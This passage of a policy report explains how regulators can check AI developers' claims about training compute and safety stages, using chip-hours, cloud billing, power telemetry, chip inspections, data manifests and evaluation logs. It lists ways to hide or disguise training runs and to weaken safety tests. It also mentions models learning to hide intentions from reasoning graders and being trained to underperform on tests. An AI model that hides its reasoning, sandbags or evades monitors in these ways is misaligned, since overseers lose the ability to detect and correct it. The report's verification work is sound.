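| Rental cost at an assumed $2 per chip-hour | $62 million | $13 million |

Each of these numbers appears in many places. The token count affects the list of training data, the step numbers in the logs and the dates of the checkpoints. If the developer reported a shorter training time, the cluster would appear to have sat idle for two months while the finance department paid for it. Engineers on call during those months would have messages about failures in a run that had supposedly ended. The false token count would also look strange to a specialist, because it would mean the developer had trained a very large model on only about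 nine tokens per parameter, compared with 39 in the true run.

The developer could leave the chip-hours unchanged and claim lower utilisation, but it would have to claim about 8%, far below the normal range. If it claimed 20%, the bottom of that range, it would still have to hide more than 18 million chip-hours.

The lie in the opening case requires much less. Training that takes 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP occupies 10,000 H100s for about 38 days at 40% utilisation. To report 9 × 10^24, the developer could leave the chips, dates and electricity bill unchanged and claim 28% utilisation, well within the normal range. If officials also asked for the architecture estimate, the developer would have to under-report its training tokens by 31%, or 7.5 trillion instead of 10.8 trillion for a model with 200 billion parameters.

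Officials can't settle such a case from chip-hours alone. Over the same 38 days, the chips could have performed 6.5 × 10^24 operations at 20% utilisation or 1.95 × 10^25 at 60%. The total exceeds the threshold if utilisation was above about 31%, so officials need good evidence of how busy the chips were.

### Ways to understate the total

A developer may be able to understate its compute by leaving out a stage, without falsifying any number. Synthetic data offers the most room for this because discarded samples leave no trace in the training set. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so a dense model with 400 billion parameters needs 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate one trillion tokens. If the developer kept only one token in ten, the model had to generate ten trillion tokens to yield that one trillion, which took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is most of the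 EU's threshold. An official who looked only at the data the developer kept would miss nine-tenths of this compute, but the logs of the machines that ran the generating model would show the full amount.

Developers can underreport the compute used for reinforcement learning in a similar way. Generating each token of an answer takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. A developer that counts only the training omits a quarter of the compute, and more if it discards many answers without training on them. Reinforcement learning can account for a large share of a reasoning model's compute, so officials should ask how many answers the model generated and how many it was trained on.

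Distillation is harder to police because the Commission lets developers leave the parent model's training compute out of the figure for the distilled model. A developer could train a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it for internal use, and train a product on its outputs with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The product's figure would be correct as long as it included the compute used to produce those outputs. The parent model is itself above the threshold, but the developer may argue that the AI Act does not apply to a model it never released, and officials may not know that the parent exists.

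Combining models can have the same effect under some rules. The Commission would add up the compute behind all the weights that went into a combined model. When a developer assembles existing models into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would instead count only the largest, for practicality. A combination of two models trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP each would then stay below the threshold. Erben and colleagues admit that developers could hide compute this way and suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if that happens.

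Another trick is to report the size of the data set instead of the number of tokens processed. One language model in the Commission's annex was trained for 164 passes over a data set of 61 billion tokens, so the right value for D is about ten trillion. A developer that reported the size of the data set would understate the compute by a factor of 164, even if every document on its data list was genuine.

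A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. Modern chips can typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, though less precisely. If a developer trained in the 8-bit format but used the 16-bit peak in the formula, with utilisation unchanged, its estimate would be about half the true figure. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so a developer can't claim that less precise operations should count for less. When a chip mixed formats, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use the peak speed of the smallest format. This may overstate the total, so it is better suited to deciding whom to question than to proving a violation.

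Developers can lawfully deduct recomputation from the compute they report, but a dishonest developer could use this deduction to justify a figure that is too low. If a training program repeats every forward pass once, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. A developer whose chips performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations this way could lawfully report 9.75 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The training program's settings show whether it repeated calculations and how many. Officials should also check that the developer has not deducted the repeated work twice, because utilisation figures based on tokens per second already exclude it.

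Developers may blame low utilisation on hardware failures. In Llama 3's training, chips failed about once every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only about 1%. A developer that blamed hardware failures for a fall from 40% to 28% would need records of far more serious ones.

### Comparing the two estimates

Erben and colleagues propose a concordance check, in which the regulator compares estimates of the same compute total made by different methods. The developer would supply one estimate based on hardware and one based on architecture. A tenfold gap between them, which Erben and colleagues call implausible, would count as evidence of non-compliance. Officials could also ask the developer to justify its inputs, or could make their own estimate. The Commission's guidelines require only one method, so officials would have to request the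 second estimate, which Article 91 allows them to do.

An alarm set at a tenfold difference catches only large falsifications. If the developer with the Llama-sized model falsified its tokens but not its chip-hours, the token-based estimate would be 9 × 10^24 and the chip-hour estimate 4.4 × 10^25. They differ by a factor of about five, so the alarm would not trigger, even though the first is below the threshold and the second is more than four times the threshold.

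Setting the level lower produces false alarms. Erben and colleagues show that, among 23 models with enough published information for both methods, the two estimates typically differ by a factor of 1.4, the same as the lie in the opening case. An alarm at 1.4 would therefore flag many honest developers. A more useful rule would be for officials to request an explanation whenever the estimates differ by more than the factor of two that is normal between honest estimates, or fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Officials would not treat either result as proof of a lie.

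Erben and colleagues would use the harmonic mean of the two estimates (2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals) as the final figure. It is closer to the smaller estimate than an ordinary average is, which is a problem when developers gain by understating. Estimates of 1.3 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^24 have an ordinary average of exactly 10^25 but a harmonic mean of 9.1 × 10^24. A developer that honestly reported the higher estimate and falsified the lower one could therefore stay below the threshold, so officials should resolve any large difference between the estimates before averaging them.

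The most serious weakness, as Erben and colleagues admit, is that a developer whose false inputs agree with one another will pass. The check may also be less independent than it looks. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by comparing the number of tokens their chips processed per second with the most they could have processed. In symbols,

U = (6 × P × D / L) / (N × H)

If this U goes into the hardware formula, N, L and H cancel out and leave 6 × P × D. The two estimates then agree because they are the same calculation, and a false token count makes both wrong. Llama's estimates differ partly because Meta's utilisation figures describe particular configurations, while its chip-hours cover the whole of training. To check one estimate against the other, officials need evidence of utilisation that does not come from the token count, such as the chips' activity logs. Some proposals would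 have the chips sign such measurements.

A regulator with the power to demand records can make it much harder for a developer to prepare a consistent lie. The numbers of chips and hours come from the people who run the cluster, the token count from the data team, and the cost from the finance department. Officials could ask for all of these at once, in the original files. They don't need a log from every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues think regulators should consider accepting averages and total running time. Officials could then ask for the complete logs from a few random days and check that they fit the averages.

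The regulator can also compare the final report with the company's planning documents. If the scaling experiments before training showed 40% utilisation and the final report claims 28%, somebody at the company should remember what caused the drop.

### Electricity, money and test scores

A regulator can estimate chip-hours from electricity use without relying on the developer's job records. Erben and colleagues suggest using the energy consumed in training to calculate how many hours the hardware ran, and then using those hours to calculate compute. They don't give an error for this method, but a rough calculation shows how large it could be.

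Suppose the opening developer's site used 13.7 gigawatt-hours of electricity during training. Officials assume that each chip, with its share of the server, network and cooling, drew between 1.2 and 1.8 kilowatts. That implies 7.6 to 11.4 million chip-hours. If utilisation could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the compute was between 5.4 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too wide a range to be useful. But if reliable logs show that utilisation was 40%, the range narrows to between 1.1 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, all of it above the threshold. The electricity bill can therefore support a case against this developer only if officials also know how busy the chips were.

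The energy figure in the developer's technical documentation may not help officials check the compute figure. Annex XI of the AI Act lets a developer that does not know a model's energy use base the energy figure on the computing resources used, so a false compute total would produce a matching energy total. Officials should ask for meter readings or the utility's bills instead. Hourly readings for the cluster could show when the training run started and stopped, but a monthly bill for a building that also served customers would be little help in checking a single run.

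Spending is a useful check on computing done by other companies. A developer that buys another company's model outputs may not know how much compute was used to produce them, but it knows what it paid. Casper and colleagues recommend separate legal thresholds for cost and compute, partly so that each can expose errors or fraud in the other. Even without a cost threshold, officials can ask why a project with a reported $13 million of computing has $62 million of invoices. If the work ran on rented chips, the cloud company's records should show the same hours as the developer's.

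Test scores are the least precise check. Language models predict text better as developers train them with more compute, and the improvement follows fairly regular curves called scaling laws. Erben and colleagues suggest using these curves to estimate a model's training compute from its performance, for instance in spot checks of models that are supposedly well below the threshold. Officials can do this without confidential information.

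Scaling curves are too flat to reveal a small lie about compute. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. By that estimate, a model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP would have an error less than 2% below that of a model trained with 9 × 10^24. Better data or a better design could easily produce the same difference. If improved methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, a developer four months ahead of its competitors would appear to have used about 1.4 times its actual compute.

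Distillation misleads the check in the same direction, because a model that learned from a stronger one performs better than its own training compute predicts. A surprisingly high score therefore gives officials a reason to request records, but could never justify a fine. Such a score would have been a good reason to question the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3, which left out the stronger model that explained the score. A developer can also make a model look weaker by training it to do badly on the tests officials use.

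## Find compute and training runs that were left out

A developer can answer every question about one training run truthfully and never mention another. Suppose a company trains a declared model on a cluster in Texas and a larger, undeclared one on a cluster in Norway. Its logs, invoices and electricity bills for Texas would be genuine and consistent, and it could give a valid zero-knowledge proof that the Texas run stayed below 10^25 FLOP. Officials could not learn from any of this evidence that the Norwegian run exists.

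A developer can also leave out part of a declared run. The developer in the opening case, for example, might hand over genuine logs for only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. To detect the omission, officials need to know how much the developer could have computed, ideally from another source, and subtract what it declared. They can start with records that other companies already keep, and examine the data centres only if those records leave a gap.

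### What cloud companies know

A cloud company's bills show which chips a customer rented and for how many hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what data these companies hold and how easily customers can falsify it. Customers can fake names and addresses, but altering the billing data on chips and hours would be very hard or impossible. Cloud companies also measure power use and network traffic to keep their machines working, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer could distort these measurements to disguise its training, but this would probably slow the training down. Cloud companies normally can't inspect a customer's code or data.

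Officials can use the billing data to calculate an upper limit on the size of any training run, by making the hardware estimate with the highest plausible utilisation. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the chip speed in the European Commission's annex, it would take about 38,000, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 3,800. Renting 3,800 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $16 million. Officials enforcing the European threshold of 10^25 would therefore have to watch many more customers than officials enforcing a threshold of 10^26.

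A developer can stay below the reporting limit at each cloud company by training halfway at one, copying the checkpoint to another, and finishing there. If the whole run took 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, each company would see only 6.5 × 10^24. Heim and colleagues compare this to money launderers breaking up a large payment to avoid automatic reports. They suggest that cloud companies estimate how fast a customer can compute as well as its total compute, so that a customer with enough chips for a reportable run stands out even if it leaves early. Officials with both companies' records could add the two halves. Records of data transfers might also help, since a checkpoint of a 200-billion-parameter model takes up at least 400 gigabytes, but customers move files of that size for many other reasons.

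Billing records are much weaker evidence when the developer owns the data centre or has close financial ties to the company that does. Heim and colleagues warn that the developer and the data centre operator then have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports, and they recommend extra outside scrutiny in these cases.

In the EU, officials may also struggle to get the records. Article 91 of the AI Act covers model developers but doesn't mention the companies that rent them chips. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so even a new legal duty on cloud companies would depend on foreign cooperation. They suggest encouraging developers to request their records from cloud companies and submit them voluntarily. This would help confirm a declared figure, but a developer hiding a run would not request records from the cloud company that hosted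 it.

### Who has enough chips

A law requiring cloud companies to identify anyone who rents large numbers of chips could reveal customers that officials don't know about. Banks already have to identify their customers under "know your customer" rules, which are meant to prevent money laundering. A 2023 American executive order told cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models and report them to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The law would have to cover the people who ultimately own each customer, because otherwise a developer could split a large rental among subsidiaries, such as by renting 800 chips through each of five.

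Customer identification doesn't reveal clusters that developers own, so officials also need to map those. Erben and colleagues suggest using public announcements, such as Meta's statement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and mandatory reports from owners. The 2023 order required companies to report clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could reach the EU's threshold in about three days. A cluster one-twentieth the size could reach it in about two months but would have been exempt from reporting. Officials should therefore base the reporting threshold for clusters on the size of the training runs they want to find.

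Chip makers' sales records can show that a company owns more chips than it admits, but they can't rule out others bought second-hand, through another company or abroad. Erben and colleagues note that only a minority of chip sellers are in the EU.

Electricity use is a cruder guide. A cluster of 3,800 H100s might draw 5 to 7 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, but power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Satellites also can't pick out an undeclared cluster inside a data centre that officials know about. Erben and colleagues would keep this kind of monitoring as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

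A determined developer might instead spread one run across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says that chip tracking and whistleblower programmes are among the best defences against this, and that limiting a site's internet bandwidth would probably not work.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Once officials know which clusters a developer controls, they can use compute accounting to compare the work it declares with the total its chips could have done. Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100s in one data centre, which provide 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days (20,000 × 90 × 24). The developer says it trained nothing above the EU's threshold and gives officials a list of its jobs.

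| Use | Chip-hours | Largest run that would fit, at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 18.0 million | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Pre-training the declared model | 6.0 million | 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Experiments and fine-tuning | 7.5 million | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Repairs and idle time | 3.7 million | 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Unexplained | 8.0 million | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The unexplained hours would be enough for an undeclared run above 10^25 FLOP if utilisation was above about 35%. This gives officials a specific question to ask, but it doesn't show that such a run took place.

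If the developer then finds genuine logs for 3.5 million of the missing chip-hours, 4.5 million remain unexplained. At 60% utilisation, the chips could have performed only 9.6 × 10^24 operations in that time using 16-bit numbers, which is below the threshold. With 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster, a run above the threshold would still be possible at 31% utilisation. To rule one out in both formats at utilisation of up to 60%, officials would have to reduce the unexplained time to about 2.3 million chip-hours, which means the developer would have to account for about 95% of its cluster's capacity.

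A developer could also spread a hidden run over several quarters, leaving a small number of unexplained chip-hours in each. Officials should add up these hours over a period at least as long as a training run might last. They should also ask when the unexplained hours occurred and on which chips. Eight million chip-hours could be 3,700 chips running day and night for the whole quarter, or thousands of short pauses between jobs. Training a large model in those pauses would be much harder.

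The developer might instead mislabel the run. A run of 10^25 FLOP could fit into 39% of the hours the developer reported as answering customers' requests. But that report would then be false, and officials could check it, for instance by comparing those hours with the number of tokens customers paid for. They could check the hours reported as experiments by asking for the largest jobs in that category and the checkpoints those jobs produced.

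The AI Act doesn't require developers to keep such an inventory. Officials would have to request the logs of the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks. If the developer owns the data centre, its staff could edit those logs.

### Shavit's chip inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check a developer's account of its chips without trusting its logs. Later papers on monitoring AI compute build on this scheme.

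A large model is too big for one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights during training. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (built-in software) copies that piece at random moments and records a fingerprint of it. The developer has to keep the copy, along with the training transcript of the run it came from. An inspector who later examines the chip reads the fingerprint and asks for the matching copy and transcript. If the developer can't match the fingerprint to a declared run, the inspector has evidence of an undeclared run. The timing has to be random because the developer could otherwise put harmless weights in memory just before each copy. Inspectors would also check the chip's serial number and look for signs of tampering. Governments would track chip sales so that the developer could not own chips secretly.

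Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips, because a large run leaves fingerprints on many of them. Suppose the developer owns C chips, each of which can perform a operations a day, and uses some of them for an undeclared run of H operations lasting T days. The firmware saves an average of f fingerprints per chip per day. If inspectors draw one sample per T days, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is

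q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−fT))

The fraction is the share of chips the run used, and the term in brackets is the chance that one of those chips saved at least one fingerprint. To find evidence with probability p, inspectors need to examine

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips, which is the spot-check formula applied to chips instead of records.

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP at a company with 100,000 H100s. About 3,800 of them running at peak speed could finish it in 30 days. If each chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of those 3,800 would hold at least one, so q, the share of the company's chips that hold evidence of the run, is about 3.6%. Inspectors would need to examine 63 chips a month, or 756 a year, for a 90% chance of finding the run. Shavit's table uses an approximation and gives 771 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check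 at least 1,000 chips a year, so one person could cover the whole company. A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more chances to find one of them.

Shavit guarantees this level of detection only for runs at least twice the legal limit. A fingerprint from before the run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. The run in the opening case exceeded the limit by only 30%, so few of its fingerprints would be incriminating. Officials could avoid this problem by requiring developers to declare every job on the cluster. Any fingerprint from an undeclared job would then be evidence of a violation.

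The scheme depends on firmware that chip makers would have to write and support. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology was still not available.

### Telling training from other work

Researchers have since looked for signs of training that can be detected without new firmware. These signs could expose a developer that trains a model during hours it reported as serving customers. They are less useful on a cluster where the developer also trains declared models, because they don't show which model the chips were training.

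Cloud companies could start with measurements they already have. Heim and colleagues cite a study that classified AI jobs with 95% accuracy from records of how the jobs used the chips. They caution that real customers' jobs vary more than the test data did, and that a 5% error rate may be too high. A cloud company that wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 lawful jobs would report 50 of them to the regulator.

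*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to detect hidden training using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that this method was 98.2% accurate, but detected only 43% of training under the most effective disguise, in which the operator makes small updates to the model between long stretches of answering requests. The operator's software also supplies the readings, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones.

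To avoid relying on that software, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other programs in five-second samples, and their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A classifier that had not been trained on the disguise being tested detected at least 99% of the training in three cases. In the fourth, which again mixed small updates with inference, it detected between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp have not shown that the method works on other chips.

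In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of one H200 chip doing its declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customers' requests, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so officials would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

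A dishonest operator could defeat Kimpson's method by secretly training during the initial recording. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of declared work made the detector miss a hidden run, and it set off no alarms that might have warned the verifier. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip runs while they make the recording.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect a large training run from the power use of a whole data centre. During a run, the chips compute together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Detecting this pattern requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second, because an electricity bill isn't detailed enough. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms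 in 1% of recordings.

The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step, but the detector still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In a small real training experiment, the disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they warn that other repetitive work can trigger the detector.

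Inspectors can also look for undeclared training runs by checking network connections, because the chips in a large run must exchange data constantly. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest restricting fast connections to groups of, for example, 128 chips. A group of 128 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, but could still serve customers. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limits could hinder lawful work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

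*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, which are devices that record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. A verifier could rerun the calculations behind those samples and check that the results agree. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that covers all traffic in and out of a data centre but passes on only hashes of it. This tap would hash a checkpoint sent to another site, but officials could recognise the hash only if they later obtained the same data.

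### What subpoenas and visits can replace

A domestic regulator can replace much of Shavit's scheme with ordinary investigation. It can demand sales records from chip makers and asset registers from developers instead of tracking every chip from the factory. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million, so a company that hid them from the regulator would probably also have to hide them from its accountants and the tax authority. Prosecutors can subpoena a cloud company and its customer at the same time, which makes it harder for the two to agree on a false account.

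Officials don't need special firmware to use Shavit's sampling method. They could pick 63 chips at random, ask for each one's complete job history over the past month, and compare these histories with the cloud company's bills or the data centre's monitoring records. If they can enter the site, they can also count the servers, match serial numbers to purchase records, and ask the engineers on duty what is running. The AI Office has no right to enter a site to check a model, so it would have to rely on documents.

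Documents are least reliable when a developer owns the data centre and only a few loyal employees know about a hidden training run. In that case, a power meter or network tap that the developer can't alter would provide evidence that a subpoena could not. But neither the AI Act's rules for models nor California's SB 53 expressly allows officials to install one.

Officials can at least make it riskier for a developer to leave out clusters abroad. They can ask for a signed list of every cluster, anywhere in the world, on which the developer or its affiliates trained models during the year. If the company leaves out a cluster in Norway, the Commission can fine it for giving an incomplete answer. An engineer who worked there would also know exactly which statement was false.

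## Check that a safety stage was carried out

Compute accounting will rarely expose a missing safety stage, because most of these stages use little compute. The supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, for example, would take roughly 250,000 H100 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or 0.6% of the quarterly capacity of the 20,000-chip data centre in the earlier example. Officials therefore have to examine the records of the stage itself, and they first need a claim precise enough to be proved false.

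### What developers promise

In the EU, the most detailed promises are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. By the time a signatory puts such a model on the market, it normally has to give the AI Office a Model Report that describes every safety measure it took and the limitations of each. The Code's examples include "filtering and cleaning training data" and "fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests". The report must also contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks".

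OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's "aspirational north star" is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's recommendations include checking training data by hand as well as automatically, and preventing automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These recommendations would become training claims only if OpenAI told an authority that a particular run had followed them.

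Some promises are too vague to check. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Two honest people could disagree about whether a release kept this promise. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its advice. Officials would do better to ask which safeguards the group recommended for the model, whether the leadership accepted them, and when each one started working.

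Disputes over such general assurances can reach the courts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that in September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to stop the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. He told OpenAI to "stop calling it safe". This is only an official's accusation, and a court would have to decide what "safe" means before deciding whether the company had misled anyone.

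The Code requires each signatory to review its safety framework at least once a year and record every departure from it, with the reasons. If staff knew about a departure and the company left it out of the review, officials could prove the omission without defining "sufficiently".

### Hazardous data

Suppose a developer falsely claims that it removed documents about making pathogens from its training data. The easiest way to do this is to filter only part of the data, perhaps because one batch arrived late. The developer could also loosen the filter until it removes almost nothing, or filter the web pages but add unfiltered scientific papers in a later training stage.

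When a developer filters its training data, it leaves behind the filter's code and settings, a job log, a list of the documents that went in and a shorter list of those that came out. There are usually also complaints from staff, because such filters discard useful text about medicine and chemistry. But a developer could have all these records and still train on the unfiltered data. Officials therefore also need the data manifest, which lists the files that the training program read, with a fingerprint of each.

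Officials can then run the same filter on a random sample from that manifest. If the filter normally rejects 0.2% of documents, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 200 rejects if the developer never applied it, about 20 if the developer skipped a tenth of the data, and none if it filtered everything. This check takes very little computing, but it doesn't reveal whether the developer loosened the filter, because the loosened filter would pass the same documents again. To detect loosening, officials can search the manifest for hazardous documents they have chosen themselves and not disclosed to the developer beforehand.

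### A stage that stopped early

The company that stopped its safety fine-tuning after 10,000 of 100,000 examples has to falsify only one word in its report, "completed". If it trained on 100 examples per step, the full stage would have taken 1,000 steps, but the shortened one took 100. The training log lists each step by number, the last checkpoint normally stores the step count, and the job scheduler records how long the chips were busy. Officials can compare these three records with the job's original settings. If they suspect forgery, they can have part of the stage repeated.

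An invoice for the examples is weaker evidence. If contractors wrote all 100,000, a genuine invoice would show only that the company had bought them. Messages between engineers are more useful, since somebody had to decide to stop the job and probably told a colleague why.

A developer can also complete the stage and then undo some of its effect by training the model to be more helpful. Officials can look for this by asking the developer to list every stage after pre-training in order, with the fingerprints of its first and last checkpoints. Each stage should start from the checkpoint that ended the previous one. If safety fine-tuning ended with checkpoint 14 and the next declared stage began with checkpoint 17, the developer has to explain what happened in between.

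### Tests with too little effort

Testing is easier to fake than fine-tuning, because a weak test produces genuine results. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task once in 50 attempts on average. Testers who try ten times have an 82% chance of seeing only failures, and they need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A developer that wants a reassuring result can limit the number of attempts, withhold tools that customers will have, or count a refusal as proof that the model lacks the ability.

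The Code requires testers to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They must also test it with tools and software that match those customers are expected to use with it. Testers need enough computing power and staff, as well as access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Officials can check these points against the logs of the testers' accounts, the number of attempts in the transcripts, and the contracts and invoices of outside evaluators. By checking the logs of the computers that ran the tests, they would also find any tests that the developer left out of its report.

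According to an April 2025 Financial Times report, relayed in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI gave testers less than a week for safety checks on a forthcoming major model. The newspaper's sources also said that OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. The Code was not finished until three months after the report, so a week of testing would not have broken a promise made under it. A regulator could have checked both allegations by obtaining the dates on which the testers had access and the fingerprint of the checkpoint they tested.

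Signatories must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their Model Report. If a developer had faked a tenth of its transcripts, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including a fake. The AI Office can ask for more, and 29 would raise the chance to 95%. It should also choose the samples itself, because a developer that draws its own can keep drawing until it likes the result.

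The Code also lets a signatory deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the signatory must send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but this doesn't have to include the test results. A developer could therefore release a model and finish testing it over the next three weeks. The dates in the transcripts would show whether it had done so.

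Developers also openly add results to old reports. OpenAI has "back-filled" four models' system cards, the documents that describe their tests and safeguards, with results on how well people can monitor the models' reasoning. Later readers may assume that the company had all the results in a card when it approved the release, so officials should keep a dated copy of each version.

### Graders that saw the reasoning

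Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor these steps for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader that sees the steps might give a low score whenever the model writes down a bad intention. The model could then learn to leave the intention out of its reasoning but still act on it. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from graders.

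OpenAI has admitted that it accidentally graded models' reasoning in some of its training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account, which OpenAI had shared in draft with Redwood, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI found the problem after it built software to detect such cases and scanned its earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories (recorded attempts at tasks). Anthropic has made a similar mistake. Redwood Research reports that graders could see the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Both companies admitted to an accident, and no regulator had established a violation.

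If a regulator had asked either company before the discovery for a signed statement that graders never saw the reasoning, an executive might have sincerely signed a false one. Officials can get better evidence by asking for the text that the training program sent to each grader. Checking 199 of these inputs at random gives a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1.5% of them, and checking 36 gives the same chance of finding one that affects 8%. Software can also search every input for passages of reasoning, so this is among the easiest safety claims to check if the developer kept the inputs.

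According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of its AI agents in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them. The same method would suit grader inputs, but it can't restore anything the developer never saved.

### A stage that ran but did not work

A regulator can use a job log or an attestation to establish that a safety stage took place, but finding out whether the stage made the model safer requires testing the model.

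Records of a developer's safety tests can be complete and accurate even when the model is not ready. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff noticed when they used a model trained for long tasks internally. The company's pre-deployment tests had not captured them. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

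The dispute over the graders is similar, because nobody denies that the mistake happened. To find out whether it did any harm, OpenAI measured how much seeing the reasoning changed the graders' scores and found no clear effect. Its measure of how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer at Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

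His remaining concern was about rare behaviour. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader gave lower scores only in those cases. That would be 15 trajectories in a million (the review prints a figure ten times higher), too few to change the average score. But reinforcement learning involves so many trajectories that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. How likely this is depends partly on how much reinforcement learning was done. OpenAI did not publish that amount because it is commercially sensitive, but a regulator could demand it.

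Redwood Research adds that OpenAI's evidence would not convince readers who assumed the company had selected it to support its conclusion. Officials have to allow for selective reporting, and they can ask for all the measurements, not just the published ones.

To test whether safety fine-tuning worked, evaluators can put the same dangerous requests to the finished model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the finished model refuses 95% of them and the other refuses 5%, the safety training clearly changed the model's behaviour. If both refuse 60%, the training achieved little, even if the logs confirm that it took place. Evaluators should then try to get around the refusals with misleading prompts or a small amount of further training, since safeguards should withstand both under the Code. If a model recovers dangerous knowledge after very little training, it may have had that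 knowledge all along, which would be a reason to examine the data filter again.

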